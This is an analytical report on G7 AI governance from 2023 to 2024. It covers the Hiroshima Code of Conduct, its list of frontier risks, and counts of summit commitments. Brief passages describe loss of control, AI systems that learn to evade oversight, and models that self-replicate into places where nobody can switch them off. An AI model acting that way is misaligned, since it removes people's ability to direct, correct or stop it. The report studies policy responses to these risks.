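# Did frontier AI safety recede from the G7 agenda after 2023?

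## What did the G7 say about the risks of advanced AI in 2023?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal club of wealthy democracies whose members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that build the newest and most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Critics have since complained that the group let the subject of safety drop. Whether they are right depends partly on what the group said in 2023. One document from that year is quite specific about dangerous capabilities, and the others are vague.

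### How the G7 agrees its texts

The G7 began in 1975, mainly as an economic forum. It is not based on a treaty and cannot enforce anything. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes that the G7 has no charter or secretariat and estimates that its seven members produced about 45 percent of the world's economic output in 2025.

A different G7 member holds the presidency each year, sets the agenda and runs the meetings, so some changes from one year to the next simply reflect the host's preferences. Ministers and working groups prepare material in their own fields, while the leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, conduct most of the negotiations behind a summit's results, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. Members do not vote but decide by consensus, with some exceptions, as Peter Boehm writes in *Whither the Gs*, an essay on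 summit diplomacy.

A leaders' statement, or communiqué, carries the most weight. All the leaders must agree on the text, so any one government can keep a phrase out of it. Ministerial declarations rank lower because only the ministers for one field agree on them, here mostly the digital and technology ministers. The wording of the 2023 texts reflects this ranking. In the G7 ministerial declaration of 30 April 2023, the technology ministers "encourage the G7 Leaders to take note" of their discussions. Three weeks later, in the Hiroshima communiqué, the leaders "task" ministers with new work.

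A chair's statement, or chair's summary, is weaker still, because the presidency issues it in its own name and the other members aren't responsible for the wording. Global News reported that at Canada's 2025 summit the United States wanted softer language on Russia and Ukraine than the others did, so the leaders issued no joint statement on the war and Canada planned to put the stronger wording in its chair's statement. The leaders did agree on six joint statements about narrower matters that year, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit*. In 2026, under France, they agreed on nine, according to Euronews (2026). A phrase in a chair's statement therefore shows little more than that the host wanted it there, and a phrase may be missing from a communiqué because a single member objected.

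### Frontier AI, safety, security and loss of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the best-known official definition from that year, in which 28 countries and the EU described models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, and a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary now. The G7 preferred the label "advanced AI systems" that year and applied it to the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. A foundation model is a large model, trained on very broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. In practice, the British and G7 labels cover much the same products.

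AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm that nobody intended. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting societies from people who use AI against them. The two overlap a good deal. For example, specialists in both want to prevent terrorists from using chatbots to plan chemical attacks. But if a system deletes a hospital's records because it misread its instructions, there is no attacker, and a government that thinks only about security may not see the case as its responsibility. Officials refer to the gravest weapons cases as CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

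Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments have not agreed on a single definition. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by independent experts, describes it as systems operating outside anyone's control, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. According to that summary, this becomes possible if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Loss of control is the hardest AI danger to recast as a security problem because it need not involve a hostile person.

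### From April to September 2023

The technology ministers met at Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ten of the 59 paragraphs in their declaration deal with AI. Most of those ten continue earlier work on the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and on making national rules compatible. The ministers opposed the abuse of AI to "undermine democratic values" and "suppress freedom of expression". In the one paragraph on generative AI, they wanted to "take stock in the near term" and suggested later talks on governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The AI paragraphs don't mention weapons or cyberattacks.

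On 20 May the leaders adopted that list almost word for word. In paragraph 38 of the communiqué, which covers AI together with the metaverse and quantum computing, they conceded that governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". They made two substantive changes. They called for the stocktaking to happen "immediately", and they asked ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would hold discussions on generative AI by the end of the year with help from the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that the G7 had helped to launch in 2020. The leaders also wanted technology companies to put "safety and security" first, but the same sentence goes on to child abuse on online platforms, so "safety" there means online safety. A count of the word "safety" in G7 texts will therefore include sentences that have nothing to do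 with frontier models.

The OECD then sent the members a questionnaire and wrote up the answers in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report its staff presented as a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The ministers met again by video on 7 September and drew from the report a list of shared concerns, including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety.

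The G7 ministers' September 2023 statement was more urgent in tone than the G7's statements that spring. The ministers wrote of "advanced AI systems" and of a need to manage new risks "most immediately and urgently". They called a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society", citing the technology's rapid improvement. In April and May, the G7 had usually described AI as "trustworthy", alone or with "human-centric". In September the ministers committed themselves to AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and that phrase appears in every main AI text the G7 published during the rest of the year.

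The G7's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI closely matched Washington's vocabulary. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* notes that President Biden signed his executive order on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy" AI on the day the code appeared. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the American developer Inflection AI, describes the code as building on commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. Having already accepted such commitments, Inflection had an interest in presenting the two as one system, and the shared vocabulary does not establish who introduced the wording to the G7. The phrase is still a useful marker because it did not last. By May 2026, the G7 technology ministers were writing "secure, responsible and trustworthy" instead.

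The September statement also contains ten draft principles, and the final version of 30 October is mostly stronger. In the draft, developers were to take safety measures "prior to deployment"; in the final text, they should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development as well as after release. The drafters added incident reporting to the line on sharing information, patterns of misuse to the line on vulnerabilities, and physical security alongside cybersecurity. They also added an eleventh principle on data quality, privacy and intellectual property. In the principle on research, they replaced "environmental" risks with "security" risks, although the detailed text below the heading still mentions climate.

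### The Code of Conduct, action by action

The G7 published three documents on 30 October 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* set out the eleven principles with short explanations. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats them as eleven "actions" with much fuller guidance. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders*, the leaders welcomed both and called on developers to commit to the Code.

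In the Code's first sentence, the G7 described it as "voluntary guidance". Organisations are free to ignore it, and it sets no penalty for those that endorse it and then break it. The drafters wrote in places that organisations "commit" to something, but this can only apply to those that have chosen to sign up. They also presented the Code as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way.

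Under Action 1, the core of the Code, developers should test their systems at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment", in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 recommended red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers should also keep track of data sets, processes and design decisions so that people can trace faults to their source. Systems should not "pose unreasonable risks", which is a loose standard because the G7 did not define "unreasonable". The risks may be "accidental or intentional", so Action 1 covers both safety and security as defined above.

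The G7 then listed seven risks to which developers should "devote attention", again "as appropriate". The last column of the table sorts these risks by likely source of harm, a classification the G7 did not make.

| Risk | Wording in the Code | Likely source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | systems that "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors" | Hostile people |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Hostile people |
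| Health and safety | "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Hostile people or malfunction |
| Self-replication | models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Mainly the system itself |
| Societal risks | "harmful bias and discrimination", breaches of privacy law | Mainly poor design |
| Democratic values and human rights | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Hostile people or poor design |
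| Chain reactions | effects on "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity" or a community | Any of these |

This list is the most specific thing the G7 wrote about dangerous AI in 2023, and it appears only in the Code, not in the otherwise similar Guiding Principles. The leaders' own statement of that day is three paragraphs long and mentions none of the seven items. On risk, the leaders recognised only a need "to manage risks" and to protect society and democratic values. A later communiqué that doesn't mention biological weapons or self-replicating models should therefore be compared with the leaders' statement, which didn't mention them either. The fair test for the Code's list is whether the G7 kept the Code in use.

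Under Action 2, developers should watch for "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" after release, fix what they find and keep records of it. The G7 encouraged them to let outsiders help, for example by offering bounties to people who report weaknesses responsibly.

Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases". The report should cover evaluations for safety, security and societal risks, the system's limits, its effects on matters such as bias and privacy, and the results of red-teaming on its fitness for "moving beyond the development stage". This is the closest the Code comes to a condition on release, but it only requires disclosure. The Code sets no risk threshold above which a developer must hold a model back, unless one counts the preamble's general statement that organisations should not develop or deploy systems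 that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights".

Action 4 extends the disclosure to other developers, governments, civil society and academia. The information to share includes evaluation reports, "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities", and attempts by "AI actors" to get round safeguards. "AI actors" almost certainly means people rather than AI systems, since the ministers had used the term in September for developers, deployers and users.

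Under action 5 of the Code, developers should adopt, publish and regularly update risk management policies, and train staff to follow them. Under action 6, on security, they should protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of it. They should store the weights in a secure environment with limited access, guard against insider threats and review their defences regularly. The aim is to reduce both unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release".

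The remaining actions have less to do with catastrophe. Action 7 asks for watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that users can recognise AI-generated content. The embedded data should identify the service that made the content but need not identify the user. Action 8 gives priority to research on safety, security and trust, and lists many examples, from protecting children to countering disinformation. Action 9 asks developers to apply advanced AI to the climate crisis, global health and education. Action 10 promotes international technical standards, and action 11 covers the quality of training data, personal data and copyright.

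Even when it was most focused on safety, the G7 also wrote about opportunity. The leaders' October statement opens with the "innovative opportunities and transformative potential" of AI before turning to the risks. Economic language in a later text would therefore mark a change only if the text contained nothing like action 1.

Jessica Rapson (2024), in *The G7's Response to AI Governance*, a short assessment for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, found the binding language "relatively weak". She objected that the G7 had promised no money for safety research and had recommended security controls without specifying them. She is right about the money but slightly overstates the problem with security. Action 6 does name measures, including access limits on unreleased weights, though it sets no level of protection that an outsider could check. Rapson considered the transparency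 reports and watermarking the most concrete parts, and they are where a reader can see whether a developer has kept its commitments.

### Whether the G7 mentioned loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the Code, the Guiding Principles, the ministers' statements of September and December, or the leaders' October statement. Nor does it appear in the AI passages of the April declaration, the May communiqué or the leaders' December statement.

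The entry on self-replication comes nearest to describing a loss of control. A model does no damage merely by copying itself or training another model, but people worry that copies could spread to places where nobody can find them or switch them off. The G7 listed the capability without explaining this worry. The entry on chain reactions mentions nothing larger than "an entire city", a field of activity or a community, so the wording does not cover scenarios in which humanity as a whole loses control of AI.

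Two days after the Code appeared, all seven members and the EU attended the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. There they joined China and others in a declaration that did raise the possibility of losing control of AI, though it too lacks the exact words "loss of control". It warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", alignment being the effort to make an AI system do what people want. It also refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

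The G7 governments were therefore willing to endorse the idea in the same week that they left it out of their own Code. The texts contain no explanation for this. A plausible reason is that the Hiroshima work grew out of the spring agenda of copyright, transparency and disinformation, whereas Britain had convened its summit specifically on frontier AI. Because the G7's own 2023 baseline does not include loss of control, a later G7 text that omits it drops nothing the group had said, while one that names it goes further than the group did that year.

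### The December framework

On 1 December 2023 the G7 ministers combined the year's work in the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which they attached to their statement. It has four elements: the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the Code and a set of joint projects, mainly on telling AI-generated content from real content. The ministers extended the eleven principles to "all AI actors", so companies that only deploy or use advanced systems should also follow them where relevant. They added a twelfth principle on responsible use and digital literacy, and noted that users of open-source models are not exempt.

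Five days later the leaders endorsed the package in the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023) and called it "the first successful international framework" of its kind. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and Next Steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, similarly describe it as the first policy package that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on for the responsible stewardship of AI. These claims about being first and about agreement among governments do not show that any developer had changed its behaviour, and developers had had little time to do so by December 2023.

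The ministers' work plan mattered more in later years than their praise. They planned to win support from governments outside the G7, persuade more developers to commit to the Code, and list those that did on a website. They also repeated their October promise to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help organisations "stay accountable". This was the only part of the 2023 package that could help hold developers to the voluntary code. The ministers left it for 2024, when Italy took over the G7 presidency, and it later led to a scheme for companies to report publicly.

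## How can one tell whether a subject has left the G7 agenda?

After the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, Shamir and Khullar (2025) wrote in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading AI models had been "mostly absent from discussions". Most outsiders don't hear those discussions, so they have to judge from what the G7 publishes and what its officials do afterwards. A subject can recede in the sense that leaders write less about it, make fewer promises about it, or let the work on it lapse between summits.

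How much G7 leaders say about a subject and how much the G7 does about it can move in opposite directions. In May 2023 the leaders made only six promises about AI, by the count explained below, in texts that ran to about 30,000 words. One of the six, a single sentence, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the Code of Conduct that October and accounted for most of the G7's safety work that year. Leaders can also spend a long paragraph on a danger without asking anybody to do anything about it. And once officials have a working group or a reporting scheme running, they can keep it going for years without any communiqué mentioning it, although it probably gets harder to find money and staff for something leaders never mention.

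### How the Toronto researchers count promises

The G7 Research Group in Toronto produces the usual figures by listing the "commitments" in each summit's texts. Its coders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A commitment must set out a distinct action or goal and be specific enough to measure. It must also bind the members politically, concern the future, and apply to the members themselves or to bodies they control.

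Whether a statement counts as a commitment depends largely on its verb. "Will", "commit", "pledge" and "agree" normally make a commitment. "Welcome", "urge" and "note" don't, and "call on" doesn't unless the members control whoever they are calling on. "Encourage", "promote" and "support" depend on context. Coders also split sentences, so a pledge to cut energy imports through conservation and through alternative energy sources becomes two commitments. When leaders repeat an old promise, coders count it again, on the assumption that promises fade without renewal.

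These rules give an odd result for 2023. Under the manual, neither the G7 leaders' October statement on the Code of Conduct nor the Code's eleven actions would count, because the leaders only "welcome" the Code and the actions are requests to companies, which the G7 doesn't control. This didn't affect the summit count, which covers only what leaders issue at the summit itself. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* says the word count for 2023 would have been higher had the Hiroshima AI Process started at the May summit instead of in October. In fact the process started before October, and only its results came that month.

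### The counts from 2018 to 2026

In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) found no AI commitments at any summit before Charlevoix in 2018. The table uses his AI figures up to 2025. The totals and the 2026 figures come from Kirton (2026), *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*. The last column divides the AI figure by the total.

| Summit | Words in leaders' texts | All commitments | AI commitments | AI share |
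|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 Charlevoix | 11,224 | 315 | 24 | 8% |
| 2019 Biarritz | 7,202 | 71 | 1 | 1% |
| 2020 (US, virtual) | 795 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 2021 Cornwall | 20,677 | 429 | 1 | under 1% |
| 2022 Elmau | 19,179 | 545 | 0 | 0% |
| 2023 Hiroshima | 30,046 | 698 | 6 | 1% |
| 2024 Apulia | 19,795 | 469 | 25 | 5% |
| 2025 Kananaskis | 6,140 | 150 | 47 | 31% |
| 2026 Evian | 9,161 | 172 | 0, plus 10 on children's online safety | 0% |

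AI did not recede as a subject between 2023 and 2025, since leaders made nearly eight times as many commitments on it at Kananaskis as at Hiroshima. Critics object to the kind of commitment. Kirton finds that 21 of the 24 Charlevoix commitments (88 percent) dealt with risks, against eight at Kananaskis (17 percent).

The drop from 88 to 17 percent in the share of commitments labelled "risks" reflects a real change of tone, but it is weak evidence about frontier safety, which none of the labelled commitments covered at either summit. Kirton's label is very loose. His Charlevoix list includes promises to encourage investment in AI, promote its use by companies, support lifelong learning and exchange information on training. At most three of the 24 commitments on that list can lack the label, so he must have applied it to at least one of these four. Only three of the 24 mention safety, and none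 deals with what a very capable model might do or help someone to do. The eight labelled commitments from Kananaskis concern matters such as privacy, intellectual property, retraining and the side effects of data centres' energy use.

Kirton also gives the risk share only for the two Canadian summits, not for 2023 and 2024, which matter most here. A crude substitute is to count the entries in his lists that contain the word "risk". Five of the 25 entries for 2024 do, and none for 2023 or 2025. In 2018 the word appears only in phrases about people "at risk of being left behind". By this measure, leaders promised more about AI risk at the 2024 summit than at the 2023 summit, which led to the Code.

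Kirton's counts of AI commitments for 2025 are inconsistent. He writes 47 in one sentence and 49 in the next, and his itemised list is headed 47 but has 48 numbered entries. Forty-seven is the safest figure for the leaders' AI statement because it fits both his 17 percent and Scott's estimate that AI accounted for just over 67 percent of 70 technology commitments. The chair's summary contained one more AI commitment.

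The share is more likely to mislead. Kirton's 36 percent is 47 AI commitments out of the 130 in the summit's separate statements. Adding the 18 commitments in the chair's summary brings the total to 148 and lowers the share to 32 percent. Other pages from the group put the total at 149 or 150, which makes little difference. *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* (Goheen and van Nieuwstadt, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the commitments were on the digital economy, which includes quantum technology as well as AI. The match with the number of AI commitments is a coincidence, and AI's own share was about a third.

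The 2024 figures are also inconsistent. Scott says AI made up over 85 percent of that year's 33 technology commitments, which would be at least 29, but Kirton lists 25 AI commitments. Two of those 25 are repeats. The leaders promised an action plan on AI at work and a brand for the Code of Conduct in both the preamble and the body of the text, and the coders counted each promise twice.

Recounts also change the numbers. On the last day of the 2026 summit, Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Significant Performance So Far*, counted 13 commitments in the leaders' text on cancer and 22 in the one on geopolitics. Six weeks later he counted 18 and 19. Errors of that size are too small to explain a rise from six to 47, but they mean that a difference of four or five between two summits means very little.

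The 2026 entry is the clearest example of a count missing the subject altogether. Kirton writes that the leaders made no commitments on AI beyond the ten on children's safety online (elsewhere he writes "few"). But in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders cited the rapid progress of frontier models and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. In 2024 the coders had counted a similar request to labour ministers as an AI commitment. In 2026 they classed every commitment in the growth statement as macroeconomics, so any they counted from that passage do not appear under AI.

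The research group that produced a zero for Evian also published two more favourable assessments of the summit. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set and Met* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which grades the summit against goals set beforehand, gave it a B for cooperation on AI risk, mainly on the basis of the same request from finance ministers. That seems generous for a request to hold discussions. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, compared Evian favourably with earlier years and thought it had "more than compensated" in substance for its smaller share of digital commitments, partly because the heads of the leading AI companies attended.

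### What the compliance scores cover

The group also checks whether members keep their commitments. Each year it picks about 20 and scores every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for no compliance or for acting against the commitment. It converts the averages to percentages, with 0 becoming 50 percent. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen 2026) gives an average of 80 percent.

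On AI, Kirton reports average compliance of 92 percent since 2018, against 78 percent for all subjects since 1975, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise. But the 92 percent comes from just four commitments:

- retraining workers (2018), 75 percent
- sharing research on AI (2019), 100 percent
- supporting the Global Partnership on AI (2021), 94 percent
- setting up the Hiroshima AI Process (2023), 100 percent

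Scott, using 22 commitments on digital subjects generally, gets 74 percent, which is below the G7's overall average.

Later assessments have not dealt any more directly with frontier risk. The AI chapter in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) covers AI at work. For 2025, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports a score of 91 percent on the technology commitments. The group had assessed six of them: three on quantum technology, one on digital divides, one on AI for small firms and one on AI in energy systems. Of all the commitments the group has assessed, the 2023 one comes closest to a promise about advanced models, but it only required ministers to set up a discussion. They did so and scored 100 percent, which does not measure whether any developer tested its models more carefully.

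The selection rules make this gap likely to persist. Under the manual's guidelines, researchers should choose commitments roughly in proportion to each document's share of the total, and may prefer promises that governments can fulfil within a year and that leave public evidence. If leaders write little about frontier risk, the group will seldom test them on it. A government can also get credit for a promise it fulfils by chance.

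The manual reports 78 percent interim compliance with firmly worded Kananaskis promises and only 35 percent with weakly worded ones, but this comparison should be set aside. The method halves the scores of weakly worded promises before averaging, and 35 appears to be the halved figure. The true figure must have been about 70 to produce the group's overall interim score of 75 percent. Compliance with weakly worded promises was therefore slightly lower, and there is no sign that governments ignored them.

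### Length, rank and deadlines

Scott counts 3,927 words on digital subjects in the 2023 summit texts, 13 percent of the total, and 2,157 words in 2025, 43 percent. The number of words fell by almost half while the share more than tripled, because Canada replaced the long communiqué with a handful of short statements. The two measures therefore support opposite conclusions about whether digital subjects receded. The choice of measure also matters for commitments. AI's share of them grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2025, but the number of AI commitments didn't quite double.

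Counting commitments also hides differences in rank. The summit totals leave out ministers, who can be more active than leaders. By Kirton's count, the industry and technology ministers made 31 AI commitments at their March 2024 meeting, six more than the leaders made that June. Within a summit, the group gives commitments in the chair's summary the same weight as those in joint statements. If the 2025 Kananaskis summary was agreed, as Kirton describes it, equal weight is justified there, but it would not be for an ordinary chair's summary.

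The most serious flaw in counting commitments is that a mention counts the same as a task. Kirton's list for 2025 counts "We will power AI now and into the future" as one commitment, and the leaders' instruction to ministers to deliver a workplan on AI and energy "before the end of this year" as another. Nobody could say when the first had been met or broken. The second had a recipient, a product and a date, and the energy ministers agreed a plan in Toronto at the end of October. Kirton's group records deadlines separately, and found a precise one in only eight of the 172 commitments made at Evian. The leaders' request about frontier models has no deadline. One dated instruction to a named body is better evidence that a subject is still on the agenda than a dozen general statements.

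### Six checks on the content of a text

A reader can avoid most of these problems by checking what the drafters wrote about advanced AI. The table lists six questions, with the answers for the G7's October 2023 Code of Conduct. For a safety text, one would expect the answers to be "yes" to the first five questions and "no" to the last.

| Did the drafters... | October 2023 Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
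| name CBRN or cyber misuse? | Yes | Both are in the list of risks for testing |
| name loss of control or unintended behaviour? | Yes, for unintended behaviour only | "unintended capabilities", accidental risks, self-replication |
| ask for testing before release? | Yes | Tests "in particular before deployment" |
| ask for risk or incident reporting? | Yes | Public transparency reports; sharing of incident reports |
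| give a body a task on frontier risk? | Yes, barely | The G7 promises proposals for monitoring tools |
| give more space to adoption, energy and growth than to risk? | No | One action in eleven is about beneficial uses |

These questions need rules because the answers depend on how strictly one applies them. For the first, a document must mention weapons or cyberattacks as things AI could make easier; a general reference to "security risks" is not enough. On testing, it must ask for tests before release, since monitoring afterwards is a different and weaker request. Reporting, voluntary or not, can mean either publishing risk assessments or telling others about incidents.

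The question about loss of control also covers unintended capabilities, and governments treat the two differently. An unintended capability is something a model can do that its developer didn't plan. It could be harmless, and people could still switch the model off. The Code gets a "yes" because it goes beyond deliberate misuse. A text that named loss of control outright would go considerably further but get the same answer, so it helps to note which of the two a text covers.

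For the Code, the hardest question is whether it gives a body a task. It addresses its actions to companies, which the G7 cannot instruct, so the "yes" rests on the governments' promise to propose monitoring tools, a job they gave themselves with no deadline. A stricter reader could reasonably answer "no".

The space a text gives to risk and to economic benefit is the easiest thing to measure, but also the easiest to distort. A fair comparison covers only the passages on AI and leaves out sentences that are about neither risk nor economic benefit. The Code clearly gives more space to risk. It never mentions energy or economic growth, and the only "adoption" it discusses is the adoption of technical standards. Some sentences belong partly on each side. At Charlevoix, for example, the leaders promised to encourage industry to invest in AI that supports growth "while addressing issues" of safety,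 liability and bias. If the result for a whole text depends on a few such sentences, the two sides are about equal.

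## Did the 2024 Italian presidency already turn towards jobs and adoption?

The G7 largely turned towards jobs and adoption under Italy, which took over the presidency in January 2024. Most of the AI projects the group started that year aimed to help companies, workers, governments or poorer countries use the technology. The G7 also kept the Code of Conduct and began work on the monitoring that Japan had left to its successor, but ministers and leaders wrote almost nothing that year about the specific dangers listed in the Code.

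The industry, technology and digital ministers agreed a declaration on 15 March, the leaders issued a communiqué on 14 June, and the digital ministers issued a further statement on 15 October. All three texts date from Joe Biden's presidency, before Donald Trump won the US election on 5 November, so the second Trump administration did not cause any tilt towards adoption in them.

In early January, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni named Africa and the dangers of AI as key themes for the year, according to Reuters' *Africa, AI to be key G7 issues for Italy, Meloni says*. The danger she singled out was to the labour market, about which she was "hugely concerned". Jobs therefore entered the Italian agenda as a worry about AI as well as a promised benefit, but this worry differed from those behind the Code.

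### Industry ministers join the talks in March

Shortly before the March meeting, Greco, Marconi and Maremonti (2024) of the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a think tank in Rome, described Italy's plans in *The Transformative Potential of AI and the Role of G7*. They wrote that Italy had invited industry ministers as well as digital ones, with a day for each field, because it wanted new technologies to raise industry's "productivity and competitiveness". They thought Italy should prioritise small firms, the public sector, and research and development. Small and medium-sized firms provide nearly half of the world's jobs, they noted, but the early users of AI had typically been large corporations or specialised start-ups.

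The ministers gave AI far more space in 2024 than they had a year earlier. In April 2023, ten of their 59 paragraphs dealt with it. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), about 25 of 62 did, going by the paragraph numbers in the Japanese translation, *閣僚宣言* (2024). Seven of those paragraphs are about AI in industry, five about AI in the public sector and three about the Hiroshima AI Process, which also has one of the four annexes.

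The ministers ordered a report, due by the end of the year, on what helps or hinders companies, especially the smallest ones, in adopting AI. It was to include policy options for governments. They also wanted a toolkit for using AI in the public sector and noted Italy's proposal for an AI Hub for Sustainable Development, with a focus on Africa.

They described the risks broadly and in mild terms. They listed threats to privacy, "security and safety", intellectual property and the environment, as well as hate speech, disinformation and widening digital divides. In the passage on industry, they added "cyber-enabled threats", inequality and bias. They promised a balance between "fostering innovation and the need for appropriate guardrails". They did not mention weapons, self-replication or models with unexpected abilities, and they dropped the urgent tone of their September 2023 statement.

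In the 2023 Code, the G7 used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" to introduce instructions to the developers of advanced systems. The ministers' March 2024 declaration repeats the phrase more than 20 times but applies it mostly to users, for example when it refers to the "safe, secure, and trustworthy adoption of this emerging technology" by companies.

The annex on the Hiroshima AI Process is the exception. In it, the ministers planned to "identify, develop, and introduce" tools for monitoring how organisations apply the Code, with support from the OECD. They wanted these tools to make developers more accountable and help governments understand the Code's "impact and effectiveness", which they had not raised so directly in 2023. They also planned to win over more countries and organisations and continue joint projects on disinformation and transparency. Elsewhere in the text, they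 welcomed Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, "focused on advanced AI risks", and looked forward to the next summits in South Korea and France. They did not mention AI safety institutes, the public bodies that some governments had begun to set up to test advanced models.

Governments summarised the declaration in different ways. British officials published it under the heading "deployment of AI and innovation". Their page, *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2024), lists the report on adoption first, followed by quantum technology, semiconductors and communications networks. It omits the Hiroshima work, even though Britain had hosted the safety summit only four months earlier. Japan, whose government had begun the Hiroshima process, covered all three planned actions in its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' summary, *閣僚宣言の主なポイント*. The Hiroshima work comes fifth of six headings there,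 following the declaration's own order.

### What the leaders agreed in Apulia

At their June summit in Apulia, the G7 leaders made two promises about AI in the preamble of their communiqué. They would launch an action plan on AI at work and develop a "brand", or label, for organisations that take part in reporting under the Code. The rest of the text is less evenly split between jobs and the Hiroshima work.

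*The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2024) counts 1,389 words in the communiqué's section on AI, science and technology, or 7 percent of the whole. One paragraph of about 200 words covers nearly everything the leaders agreed on governing AI, including the Code. The paragraph on jobs is about as long. About 160 more words cover developing countries, and shorter passages cover small firms and the public sector. The leaders welcomed the public-sector toolkit in June, before the ministers presented it in October.

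In the paragraph on governance, the leaders looked forward to a pilot of the Reporting Framework before the ministers' October meeting. Under the framework, developers would describe how they follow the Code. The leaders also said they were "committed to deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI", to reach a "shared understanding of risk management" and to advance technical standards. This is the only sentence about public institutes in the main AI texts of 2024.

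The word "safety" is missing from that sentence, although Britain, the United States and Japan had all set up AI safety institutes by then. The omission may mean little, since the European Union had an AI Office instead of a safety institute and the drafters may have wanted a phrase that covered both. But the vague wording allowed different readings. Marconi, one of the IAI researchers, later summarised the promise as cooperation among bodies working on standards and did not mention testing dangerous models.

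The leaders' instruction on jobs was much more specific. They asked their labour ministers for an action plan with "concrete actions" on decent work, workers' rights and retraining, and the ministers had it ready by their meeting in Cagliari in mid-September. The leaders gave the institutes no product to deliver and no deadline, though the pilot run by the OECD did have a deadline and met it.

The leaders came close to the Code's concerns in two other places. They promised "responsible innovation of biotechnology, including its convergence with AI", but did not mention weapons in that sentence, although the Code had listed biological weapons among its risks. They also encouraged more countries to endorse existing declarations on the responsible military use of AI.

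Italy's concern with people affected by AI also had an ethical side that had little to do with economic growth. Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, opened the leaders' discussion of AI. According to Kirton, he described the technology's benefits and dangers and called for principles to guide its development and use. The leaders added that AI must not interfere with "the decision-making power of judges". These are risks of AI, but they are not specific to the most capable models.

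### Two meetings in October

Italy split the industrial and digital subjects between two meetings in the autumn. The industry ministers met in Rome on 10 October, and Italy's summary of the meeting as chair (G7, 2024) opens with economic growth and industrial competitiveness. The digital ministers met in Cernobbio on 15 October.

The G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) is short. The ministers welcomed the toolkit for the public sector, a collection of examples of digital government, and a comparison of national digital identity schemes before turning to the Code. They had discussed the results of the pilot, aimed to advance the Reporting Framework "by the end of the year", and said work on the brand would continue. In March they had written of "monitoring" how organisations apply the Code, and the leaders repeated that word in June. In October the ministers wrote only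 of "reporting", which is more accurate because developers answer questions about themselves.

They referred to danger only when they said the toolkit will help the public sector "manage the risks of AI". They did not mention the safety institutes or name any severe risk. The Italian government similarly said in the Department for Digital Transformation's *The G7 Tech and Digital Ministerial Meeting’s Joint Statement* that its work that year had included coordinating efforts on ethical AI in the public sector, access to digital public services, and approaches to digital identity.

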